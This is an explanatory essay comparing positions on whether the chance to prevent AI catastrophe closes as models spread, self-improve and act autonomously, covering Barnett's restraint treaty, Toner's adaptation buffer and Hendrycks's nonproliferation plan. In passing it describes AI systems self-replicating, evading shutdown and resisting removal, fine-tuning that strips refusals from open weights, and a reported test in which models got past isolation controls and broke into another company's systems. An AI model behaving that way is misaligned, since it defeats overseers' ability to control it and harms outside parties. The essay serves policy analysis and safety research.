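# Whether the chance to prevent AI catastrophe closes as models spread, improve themselves and act alone

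## The argument and the terms it depends on

The closing-window argument is that people can prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) only for a limited time. Its proponents think that once many people have dangerous AI models, or those models can improve their own successors or operate without people, almost nothing will reduce the risk. They use "catastrophe" to mean an event that kills thousands or millions of people, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a country's power grid, or, at the extreme, human extinction. Mitigation means anything that lowers the chance of such an event or the harm it does, whether by stopping development, limiting access or strengthening defences.

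Critics often accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion. Some think each new danger comes with a warning period that society can use. Others think the deadline matters less than how well society withstands harm from any source. Much of the argument depends on the fact that an AI model is physically a file, so understanding what that means helps show where critics disagree.

### Weights, training and inference

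The models at issue are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. A computer sets the weights during training by repeatedly feeding the network large amounts of text or other data, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Training produces a file of weights, and running that file to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

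Inference, or running a trained model, takes far less equipment than training one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models the company gave away, reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished model is a file of about 65 gigabytes and runs on one chip.

Most of that gap comes from repetition. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its much larger V4 Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By a common rule of thumb, a token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in use, because the computer must also work out how to change the weights. So the first stage of training took roughly as much arithmetic as 100 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A developer needs a huge cluster to finish that in months, while a user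 only needs enough memory to hold the file and enough speed for one answer at a time. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of the model-running software vLLM, the file is just under 900 gigabytes and the model can run on a single server with eight chips.

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is a detailed recent statement of the argument. Barnett writes that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. He adds that this difference belongs to current methods and that later ones might make it less clear. The comparison also assumes a single copy of the model, and running thousands of copies at once or serving millions of customers still takes a great many chips.

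A developer's control over a model depends on what it does with the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them in private and change them. A short bout of extra training, called fine-tuning, can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI released its open-weight models, it acknowledged that it could not later add safeguards against attackers who do this, or revoke their access. Open weights also bring real benefits to research and business, especially for people without much money, as Bengio and colleagues note. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for taking arrangements between open and closed seriously, but it too starts from the fact that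 nobody can recall a model after release.

### The argument in five steps

With those terms in hand, the argument is short:

1. Unless someone stops them, developers will build catastrophically dangerous models.
2. Those models, or others equally capable, will spread to many people and organisations.
3. Nobody can reverse the spread.
4. Once models can improve themselves and act alone, the remaining points at which humans could step in disappear.
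5. So mitigation has to come first, before such models exist or at the latest before they spread.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers a model that can cause large-scale harm directly, a model that can substantially help to build one that does, and a model that somebody could modify into either. A system that is very good at AI research would qualify even if it had no information about viruses or power grids. Under this broad definition the deadline comes earlier, and a government that waited for a model that can itself build a weapon would be waiting too long. The breadth also makes the first step easier to believe, because companies want to own models that speed up research, and the danger of such a model is less obvious than that of one that can design a pathogen.

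The second step can happen without malice. A developer may publish the weights, a thief may copy them, or a rival may train an equivalent model more cheaply once methods improve. It can also happen when most developers are careful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several research groups that each hold a powerful biological model and disagree about whether to publish it. The group least worried about the risk decides for all of them, and if it has misjudged, the others cannot take the model back.

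That last point is the third step, and it follows from how files work. A file can be copied perfectly with little effort, and the copies are easy to hide. A government can send inspectors to a factory it has closed, but it has no comparable way to check that people have deleted every copy of a file.

The fourth step concerns chokepoints, places where a few people or facilities control whether something happens. At present, AI development has several, including big data centres, a limited pool of top researchers, and human operators who can switch a system off. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors and those successors do the same, would end the dependence on researchers. Autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a system to obtain computing power, copy itself and get round obstacles without help, would end the operators' ability to switch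 it off. But neither ability makes chips or electricity unnecessary, so the step is less complete than its wording suggests. Proponents have to add that self-improving systems would find ways to do much more with the chips already in circulation.

There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. If the first four are true, restricting models stops working after a certain point. Mitigation could still work, because defences might hold even if many people have dangerous models, so the argument needs an extra premise that defences would fail. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, challenges this step in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She lays out a similar argument about terrorists and hackers, and agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would try them and that society is not ready. But she rejects the inference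 that keeping models out of most hands is the only way to cope.

### Three chances, with different deadlines

Toner's objection shows why "the window" is ambiguous. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that existing strategies mostly try to affect which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread. They expect this to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they point out that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They focus on adaptation, the changes society makes so that a given capability does less damage. Mitigation can therefore mean influencing which systems are built, influencing how they spread, or adapting to them, and each has its own point of no return, after which it is no longer feasible.

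Suppose a company is about to train a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Governments have until the end of the training run to prevent the model from existing. They may lose that chance much earlier if there are too many untracked chips in circulation for them to stop the run. Once the model exists, the company can still limit who has it until it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. If only a small group has the file after that, the authorities might still halt the spread, though they could hardly be sure that no one had made another copy. The third chance, to prepare defences, opens as soon as experts can see the model coming and continues after its release. Companies that synthesise DNA can start screening their orders, and health agencies can stockpile masks and build faster vaccine production. That chance runs out only when an attack comes before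 the defences are ready, and the amount of harm still depends on how well the response goes.

Someone who says it is too late to stop dangerous AI may therefore be right about the first chance and wrong about the third. In much of the dispute, people are talking about different chances.

### Misuse and loss of control

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the Aum Shinrikyo cult, whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They ask what such a group could do with an expert AI assistant. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The two categories can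 overlap, since a person might deliberately release an uncontrolled system.

The five steps matter to different degrees for misuse and for loss of control. The risk of misuse depends almost entirely on spread, because the more people who hold a model, the more likely it is that one of them is a would-be mass murderer. A model locked inside a careful company is a much smaller worry. Loss of control hardly requires the second and third steps. One copy running inside the company that made it could be enough, so the critical moment may come when the model first exists, before anyone has released or stolen it.

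Defences against viruses and AI also differ. A vaccine stockpile works against a virus no matter who made the virus, but an AI system more capable than its opponents might learn about their defences and change its plans. Toner's case for adaptation covers only misuse, and she writes that she is "much less sanguine" about adapting to machines smarter than people. Using her argument to dismiss the whole closing-window case takes it further than she does.

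### Two older ideas

The self-improvement step goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Later writers often drop this condition, but Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

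Good wrote in the first sentence of the abstract to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People who make the closing-window argument today accept his account of the intelligence explosion, but they see the urgent task as preventing a catastrophe because they don't share his confidence that the machine would be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

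The argument's other source is a dilemma about technology in general rather than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early in its life, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify controlling it. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). This is largely because people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in the technology's survival then obstruct effective control.

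Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma": early action may lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge thought late control was expensive, but proponents of the closing-window argument go further and think it may be close to impossible, because of copying and autonomy rather than vested interests. Collingridge recommended that societies keep several technical options open and prefer decisions they could correct afterwards, which is milder than a ban. Barnett's recommendations are partly similar, since he asks governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI whether or not they ever use it.

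### Three positions and what divides them

Barnett argues that governments should secure the means to restrain AI development now, because restraint becomes far harder, and perhaps impossible, once catastrophically dangerous models exist or spread. Toner argues that, for misuse, each dangerous capability leaves an "adaptation buffer", a limited time between when people can foresee the capability and when it is widely available. She thinks society should extend that time where it can and use it to build defences. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argue that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They think governments should invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

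They part on these points:

- How quickly do capabilities spread from the frontier to models that anyone can download? A short delay shrinks Toner's buffer, but both of the others can use it: Barnett as a reason to stop dangerous models at the training stage, Kapoor and Narayanan as a reason not to count on restrictions at all.
- Can anyone make a released or stolen model safe, or get it back?
- How close are AI systems to improving themselves without human researchers?
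- How well can they already act alone, and could people stop one that was spreading?
- Will defenders use the time they get? A buffer that hospitals and power companies sleep through is worth nothing.
- Can governments still slow development, and at what cost to everyone else's freedom?
- Should they act before the danger is visible, when Barnett himself concedes that nobody knows exactly where the points of no return lie?

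## The view that AI must be restrained before dangerous models exist or spread

In *The Closing Window*, which he presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, Barnett asks whether the major powers could stop further work on frontier AI if, some years from now, they came to believe it was too dangerous to allow. He lists the developments that could leave them unable to do so, and he thinks several are already under way. He does not try to prove that advanced AI will be catastrophic or ask governments to halt it today.

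The case for restraint is easier to accept when it concerns the ability to slow or pause AI development, because people can want that ability whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 90%. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has written that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a sceptical reply from the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, quotes this passage and disputes that self-improving software would turn into an autonomous, all-powerful system. Anyone who shares that doubt will see less reason to create the option.

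### What Barnett wants to keep possible

Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that can "substantially aid" in building a harmful one. When he discusses what happens once someone trains such a model, his narrower wording covers only models that automate AI research enough to lead to a directly dangerous successor. The two versions could imply quite different deadlines, since a model may help researchers a great deal without being able to do their job.

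*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett co-wrote, sets out the restraint he has in mind as a draft treaty. (Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.) The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation. The suggested limit is about a fifth of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI has already released for free. To enforce the ban, states would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rival states check compliance. They would also restrict research that reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose models, because it would allow dangerous models to be trained within the limit. People could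 keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen ways this regime could become unworkable, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo. The ratings are "almost impossible" for five, "difficult" for six and "reversible" for four.

| Group | What goes wrong | Undoing it |
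|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States cannot find the AI chips that already exist | Difficult |
| Hardware | States cannot track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to train large models across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Better methods keep cutting the computation a model needs | Almost impossible |
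| Thresholds | A new kind of AI needs far less training, or running a model for longer makes it dangerous | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Its weights get out | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can run and copy itself without people gets out | Almost impossible |
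| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Politics | Nobody is willing to punish violations | Reversible |
| Politics | War or a shift in world power rules out a US–China agreement | Difficult |

At present the hardware group looks manageable. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the high-end chips. But the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, so a country that has shown inspectors 95% of its stock may still have enough left for a large secret training run. Monitoring can also fail. As a crude fallback, states could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would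 preserve the ban but end all the useful work the chips were doing.

The threshold group is harder, mainly because of algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by somewhere between threefold and sixtyfold a year. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 high-end chips outside the monitored centres. If a model needs 100,000 such chips today, a training run of the same length would fit on 16 chips in about eight years at the threefold rate, and in a little over two at the sixtyfold rate. Governments cannot withdraw a better method once it is public, so they can only try to stop people from finding the next one. Barnett sees more ways to respond to training spread across many small clusters, such as capping the memory of unmonitored machines or asking internet providers to look for the traffic it produces.

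Most of the political entries describe governments that could act but don't. As an economy comes to rely on AI, the immediate costs of stopping grow, and investors build data centres expecting models to keep improving. AI companies are likely to lobby against restraint and may use their systems to sway the public. Barnett nevertheless says a refusal of verification can be reversed, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

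In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives another reason to think refusal need not be permanent. Suppose each of two countries believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each has a strong reason to race if the other is racing, but if the other holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it may well prefer to hold back too. The percentages are illustrative, and Carlsmith adds that leaders who think the danger is unreal would race regardless. But if the incentives are anything like this, the obstacle is partly mutual suspicion, which can lessen.

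### One chain of failures

Barnett's table also marks which entries may cause or worsen others. In one chain, engineers find a way to disguise forbidden training as ordinary use, and other governments stop trusting chip monitoring. That failure is reversible, since better monitoring might restore trust. Until then, states may refuse verification, because a government gains little by opening sensitive sites to inspectors who cannot detect cheating. That refusal is also reversible.

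Without verification, however, the limits on research may fail. No state will restrain its scientists for long while it suspects that its rivals are not restraining theirs, and a research community that has resumed work is difficult to wind down. Its work then reduces the computation that training requires, which is almost impossible to undo. Eventually a dangerous model needs so little computation that a developer can train it below the legal limit or on an unmonitored cluster. The model's weights may then leak, or the developer may publish them.

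A released model that can do AI research then further weakens the limits on research, because they were written for human scientists whom officials could find and interview. Governments could repair the first two faults in this sequence, but almost certainly not the last three.

Each link may happen, but Barnett gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell from the chain how likely the whole sequence is. The chain is more useful for showing where the routes meet. Every hardware and threshold entry except the failure of research limits can lead directly to the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

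### Why training is the decisive moment

Before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to watch the few large computing clusters where somebody could train one. Once it exists, they have to watch every machine that could run it, and a machine with a few chips, small enough to fit in a cupboard, may be enough.

Barnett argues that training a model is enough to cause most of the trouble, even if the weights never get out. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with each group of chips holding its own copy of the weights, and they save more copies during training. Even if the company then deletes every copy, it has no reliable way to prove this to a foreign government. Other states would therefore have to assume that the model still exists and that someone may be using it. Barnett thinks they would need, at a minimum, to monitor what the developer runs and watch for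 theft, but a thief might have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

A model that can do AI research adds a second problem. It can discover better training methods just by running, so inspectors have no new training run to detect. Those methods reduce the computation needed to train the next dangerous model, and such models start to become possible below the limit on training. A company that trained such a system would have made restraint much harder for everyone, even if it kept the system locked up.

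The difference between training a model and running one is less clear than this argument assumes. *Summary* (2026), from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, covers ways to verify international AI agreements and notes that most chips used to run AI can also train it. Others would therefore have to verify a state's promise to use its chips only for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to make a model more capable without a large training run. A developer can let it work on each problem for longer, use it to teach a smaller model, or fine-tune it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

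Barnett partly answers this. If a model becomes dangerous only when someone runs it for a very long time, that may take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. And if a little fine-tuning would make a model dangerous, his definition already counts it as dangerous, so the ban should apply to the first big training run. This works for models nobody has trained yet, but not if a model that thousands of people have already downloaded turns out to be one cheap modification away from danger. The regime lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that none of them is that close to being dangerous.

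Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could cope with a dangerous model once it exists. They argue that some technologies favour the attacker, with biological weapons as a possible example, and that even where defenders win in the end, attackers may have better tools for a while. They add that superintelligence might produce entirely new kinds of weapon, and think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one of these will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

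One such technology would be enough for a disaster, but Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that come from people misusing AI. They use "irreversible" mainly to describe AI systems taking power from humans, so their case for a decades-long halt depends much more on loss of control than on terrorism.

### Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes roughly the view that some models must not spread but that a treaty against training them is hopeless. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. It relies on deterrence to restrain the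 great powers. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by stealth and, as a last resort, with missiles.

Because terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation to keep some AI capabilities from them. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They would restrict two capabilities, engineering pathogens and attacking critical infrastructure. A virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment. The software that runs a water plant may go without security fixes for years or even decades, because the plant cannot stop or because the company that wrote the software has closed. They accept that attackers have a smaller advantage against an ordinary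 web browser, which gets frequent updates.

Their plan has three layers:

- Compute security means keeping AI chips away from rogue actors, through export licences, inspections and chips that can report their own location.
- Information security means protecting model weights against theft and leaks, together with an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.
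- Safeguards apply to the models that the public can reach. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and check customers' identities so that a genuine virologist can get more help than an anonymous user.

They expect every layer to leak and hope that the leaks will not line up.

The second layer aims only to help companies withstand well-funded terrorists and employees who leak weights on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower's spies implausible. Such security could take years and would drive out foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They accept this limit because they think a terrorist group is far more likely than a rival state to release a pathogen, so a public release would alarm them much more than a theft by China.

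Hendrycks and colleagues treat a model's release as the decisive moment for misuse, whereas Barnett treats its training as decisive. They think society can manage the risk from a model that can design pathogens if it sits behind filters and identity checks, but for Barnett the existence of such a model means that much of the window has already closed. The two views are closer on loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed, and they want states to deter such projects before they get that far.

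The three layers do not contribute equally. A group that has downloaded the weights can strip out the safeguards, and denying it large numbers of chips does little good if the model runs on one. Nonproliferation then depends almost entirely on no developer publishing the weights, even in countries that never signed the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that publication is irreversible, and they do not present nonproliferation as a permanent solution. They want it to give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and harden infrastructure, a position close to Toner's.

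Governments may not use the time that way. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), written after Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, warns that restricting access can concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Restrictions may also divert money and political attention from repairing the weak systems that make cyberattacks so harmful. The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues includes those repairs, but it relies on politicians funding them while restrictions make the danger feel less urgent.

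### How far the argument holds

Barnett's ratings are coarse judgements. He writes that the widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", yet he rates the matching entries in his table "difficult". Another analyst could rate several entries a level higher or lower. The ratings also measure only whether a step can be undone, not how much damage it does. Past algorithmic progress is as irreversible as anything in the table, but it has so far not ended the chance to prevent a catastrophe.

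Barnett could reply that he does not need all fifteen ratings to be right. The argument requires only one irreversible step that would defeat the regime and that developers might plausibly take. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a strong candidate because they are so easy to copy. The core of the argument therefore rests on ratings based on physical facts about files, which are much more reliable than those based on guesses about diplomacy. These ratings cannot be used to set a date, since Barnett says that nobody knows how much of each development would be too much.

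His definition is more of a problem. If "substantially aid" means making AI researchers much more productive, then models that companies use today may already qualify, in which case the decisive moment has passed and the paper's advice comes too late. If it means replacing researchers almost entirely, the moment is still to come, but the definition loses some of the safety margin it was drawn broadly to provide. Barnett's narrower wording, about models that automate research sufficiently to produce a dangerous successor, suits his purpose better because that development would actually break the regime. But governments would find it difficult to measure, because they would have to judge what a model could lead to as well as what it can do.

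The strongest practical objection is that Barnett tests feasibility against a single, very demanding regime, which is global and verified and might have to last a long time. An obstacle that rules out this regime may not rule out a weaker one. Carlsmith thinks algorithmic progress could make a pause of several decades unworkable. Using an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, he calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. He concludes that a large coalition could probably maintain an effective pause for a few years, perhaps longer, and that those years would be the most valuable for AI safety research.

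Barnett replies that weaker aims need much the same tools. A government that only wants to slow AI down, or to require certain safety methods, still has to know who is training what. If it slows down alone it falls behind, so it will want proof that its rivals are slowing down too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for legal liability or for reports from the companies. His reply is convincing for any restraint that has to last among rivals, but it does not show that every kind of restraint becomes impossible at the same time, and a short pause could remain possible for some time after a long one no longer was.

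Others accept the value of keeping options open but object to restricting AI now. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments prepare to regulate, so that they can respond to a wide range of outcomes, and warns that heavy restrictions could push AI development into countries with less oversight. Barnett mostly recommends this kind of preparation. He wants governments to find out where chips are, fund research on monitoring, protect whistleblowers and exchange information with China. But he also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead, and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. These restrictions would affect buyers and equipment makers immediately, so his description of the costs as "relatively small" fits the preparatory measures better.

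## The view that each dangerous capability leaves a limited time to prepare

Toner disagrees with the supporters of restraint over cost. Developers spend more each time they push the frontier forward, but once one of them reaches a given capability, others can match it for less and less money. She therefore thinks governments can supervise the most expensive models for a long time. But she thinks that if they try to keep a particular capability in a few hands for more than a couple of years, they will have to watch more and more people and will still fail.

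### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple model. Chips turn money into computation, and training methods turn computation into performance:

performance = *a*(*h*(investment))

Here *h* gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys, and *a* gives the performance that developers can get from that many operations. Both improve over time. The investment needed for a given level of performance therefore falls, so more people can afford it (the "access effect"). The performance that a given investment buys also rises (the "performance effect"), so the richest developers keep moving ahead while others reach the level those developers recently passed.

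The number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods for image recognition halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Meanwhile, spending on the most advanced models rose, from at least $4.6 million to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later.

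Toner concludes that policies can target either the frontier, meaning whatever models are the most advanced at the time, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage or hack the American power grid. A frontier rule can go on covering a handful of companies because its threshold rises as they advance, whereas a fixed-capability rule covers more developers every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had taken more computation to train than GPT-3.

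In *Helen Toner* (2025), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Toner applied this idea to training compute thresholds. She would use them to pick out the newest and most capable models for extra scrutiny, because nobody yet knows what those models can do, rather than to treat every model above a fixed amount of compute as dangerous. Similarly, export controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many countries or companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

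Toner compares AI with nuclear weapons to explain why she expects rules that target a fixed capability to become intrusive. A bomb needs a lot of highly enriched uranium, and only rare, specialised plants can enrich it, so inspectors know where to look. Toner imagines that engineers keep finding ways to build a bomb with less uranium at lower enrichment. At first inspectors could still watch the big facilities. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would search more places and catch a smaller share of the people they were looking for. She writes that AI resembles this imaginary world because a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

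The comparison understates the problem in one respect. Each new bomb would still need its own uranium, but a published model costs almost nothing to copy, so the price of a capability can collapse in a day.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes preparing during the adaptation buffer, which begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. Pilz and colleagues had described a shorter "critical period", from when a large developer discovers a harmful capability until it reaches malicious or irresponsible people. Toner's period can start earlier because experts may foresee a capability before any model has it.

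Developers and governments can push back the end of the buffer by delaying release for a limited time. Toner supports the practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting better, so that it begins earlier. Toner's example is uplift trials, in which companies measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

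An example with invented numbers shows what each method achieves. Suppose experts foresee a capability at month 0, closed models reach it at month 6 and open-weight models reach it at month 12. A defence against it takes 18 months to build, and work begins at month 0, as soon as the experts give their warning. Society is exposed from month 12 to month 18.

| What changes | Open models have it | Defence is ready | Months exposed |
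|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
| Developers delay open release by three months | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 |
| Experts foresee it three months earlier | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 |
| Both | Month 15 | Month 15 | 0 |
| Nobody starts work until a closed model has it | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 |

A month's delay in releasing a model and a month's earlier warning each add a month to prepare, but a delay also keeps the model from honest users and works only if every developer who could publish an equivalent holds back. A forecast restricts nobody, though it may be wrong, and it helps only if somebody starts preparing because of it.

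Defenders might also shorten the 18 months by using the closed model from month 6 to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes the present as a "defender's window" for cybersecurity, a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. Toner also wants defenders to have the best models, but she thinks people focus too much on using good AI against bad AI. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, she points to measures that don't need a frontier model, such as testing wastewater for disease and helping the FBI detect plots early.

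A fixed three-month delay may be too short for one capability and needlessly long for another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead bases the release decision on how much harm society can absorb when the model comes out, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable later. In the toy example, the developer would wait until month 18. This approach requires a way to measure society's readiness, which *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) tries to provide. The approach also leaves open the difficult question of whose readiness counts, since people everywhere can download the model and some countries will finish their defences long after others.

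### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work out how to prepare. They divide the path to a disaster into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI target the first two stages, and adaptation targets the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy. The table applies this framework to two of their examples.

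| Kind of measure | Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Institutions hand important decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the harmful use less likely | Cooperate across borders to find and prosecute attackers | Limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defence: stop the use from causing the initial harm | Use AI to find and repair security flaws | Require human approval and audit decisions before acting on them |
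| Remedy: limit the damage that follows | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Remove harmful AI systems from their posts |

These measures take different amounts of time, so a real defence would take effect in stages rather than all at once in month 18. A hospital might install a generator long before the grid operator had replaced its old software, and an attack in month 13 would then do less damage than the same attack in month 12. Preparation therefore helps even when the buffer is too short to finish it.

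Adaptation also has to continue after the first round. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, choose and carry out responses, and measure whether they work. Societies have often been slow to adapt. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but the buffer for an AI capability may last only months.

The framework is a method for generating ideas, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that the measures in their examples would succeed. They worry that readers will take their work as a reason to neglect restrictions, and they recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually, because it gives society more time. *Beyond the Binary* similarly argues that, for open-weight models, preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI and not replace them.

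### Where the argument may fail

Toner limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience with technologies that give criminals stronger tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer of time between a closed model and an open equivalent does not help if a model gets out of control inside the company that made it. In one such case, OpenAI reports that its models, running with reduced safeguards during its own cybersecurity tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

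Bernardi's table includes a gradual loss of control. But its remedies assume that people can still remove an AI system from its role, so they offer little protection against a system that can resist removal.

Very fast progress is the other limit. Suppose AI development in the toy example goes twice as fast while the defence still takes 18 months. Closed models reach the capability at month 3 and open ones at month 6, which leaves society exposed for a year. A three-month delay then removes only a quarter of that exposure, down from half. Several dangerous capabilities might also arrive together, leaving the same engineers and officials to deal with all of them. Toner writes that she would not "particularly like our chances" if that happened within a few years, alongside economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control.

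She also worries that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) covers such advances, which come from outside the model itself, and recommends resilience for risks that other forms of governance cannot catch. Because these models have already been released, only an early forecast could provide a buffer.

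### What a supporter of restraint would answer

Barnett accepts that the computation needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. He describes an end point at which a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on computation no longer work. But the uranium comparison holds only if nobody can stop the required amount from shrinking, and he wants to stop it by limiting research.

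This reply is fair because Toner's comparison shows only that access controls fail while the technology keeps improving. But restricting research would also be intrusive, and Barnett concedes that it would work much less well once AI systems could do the research.

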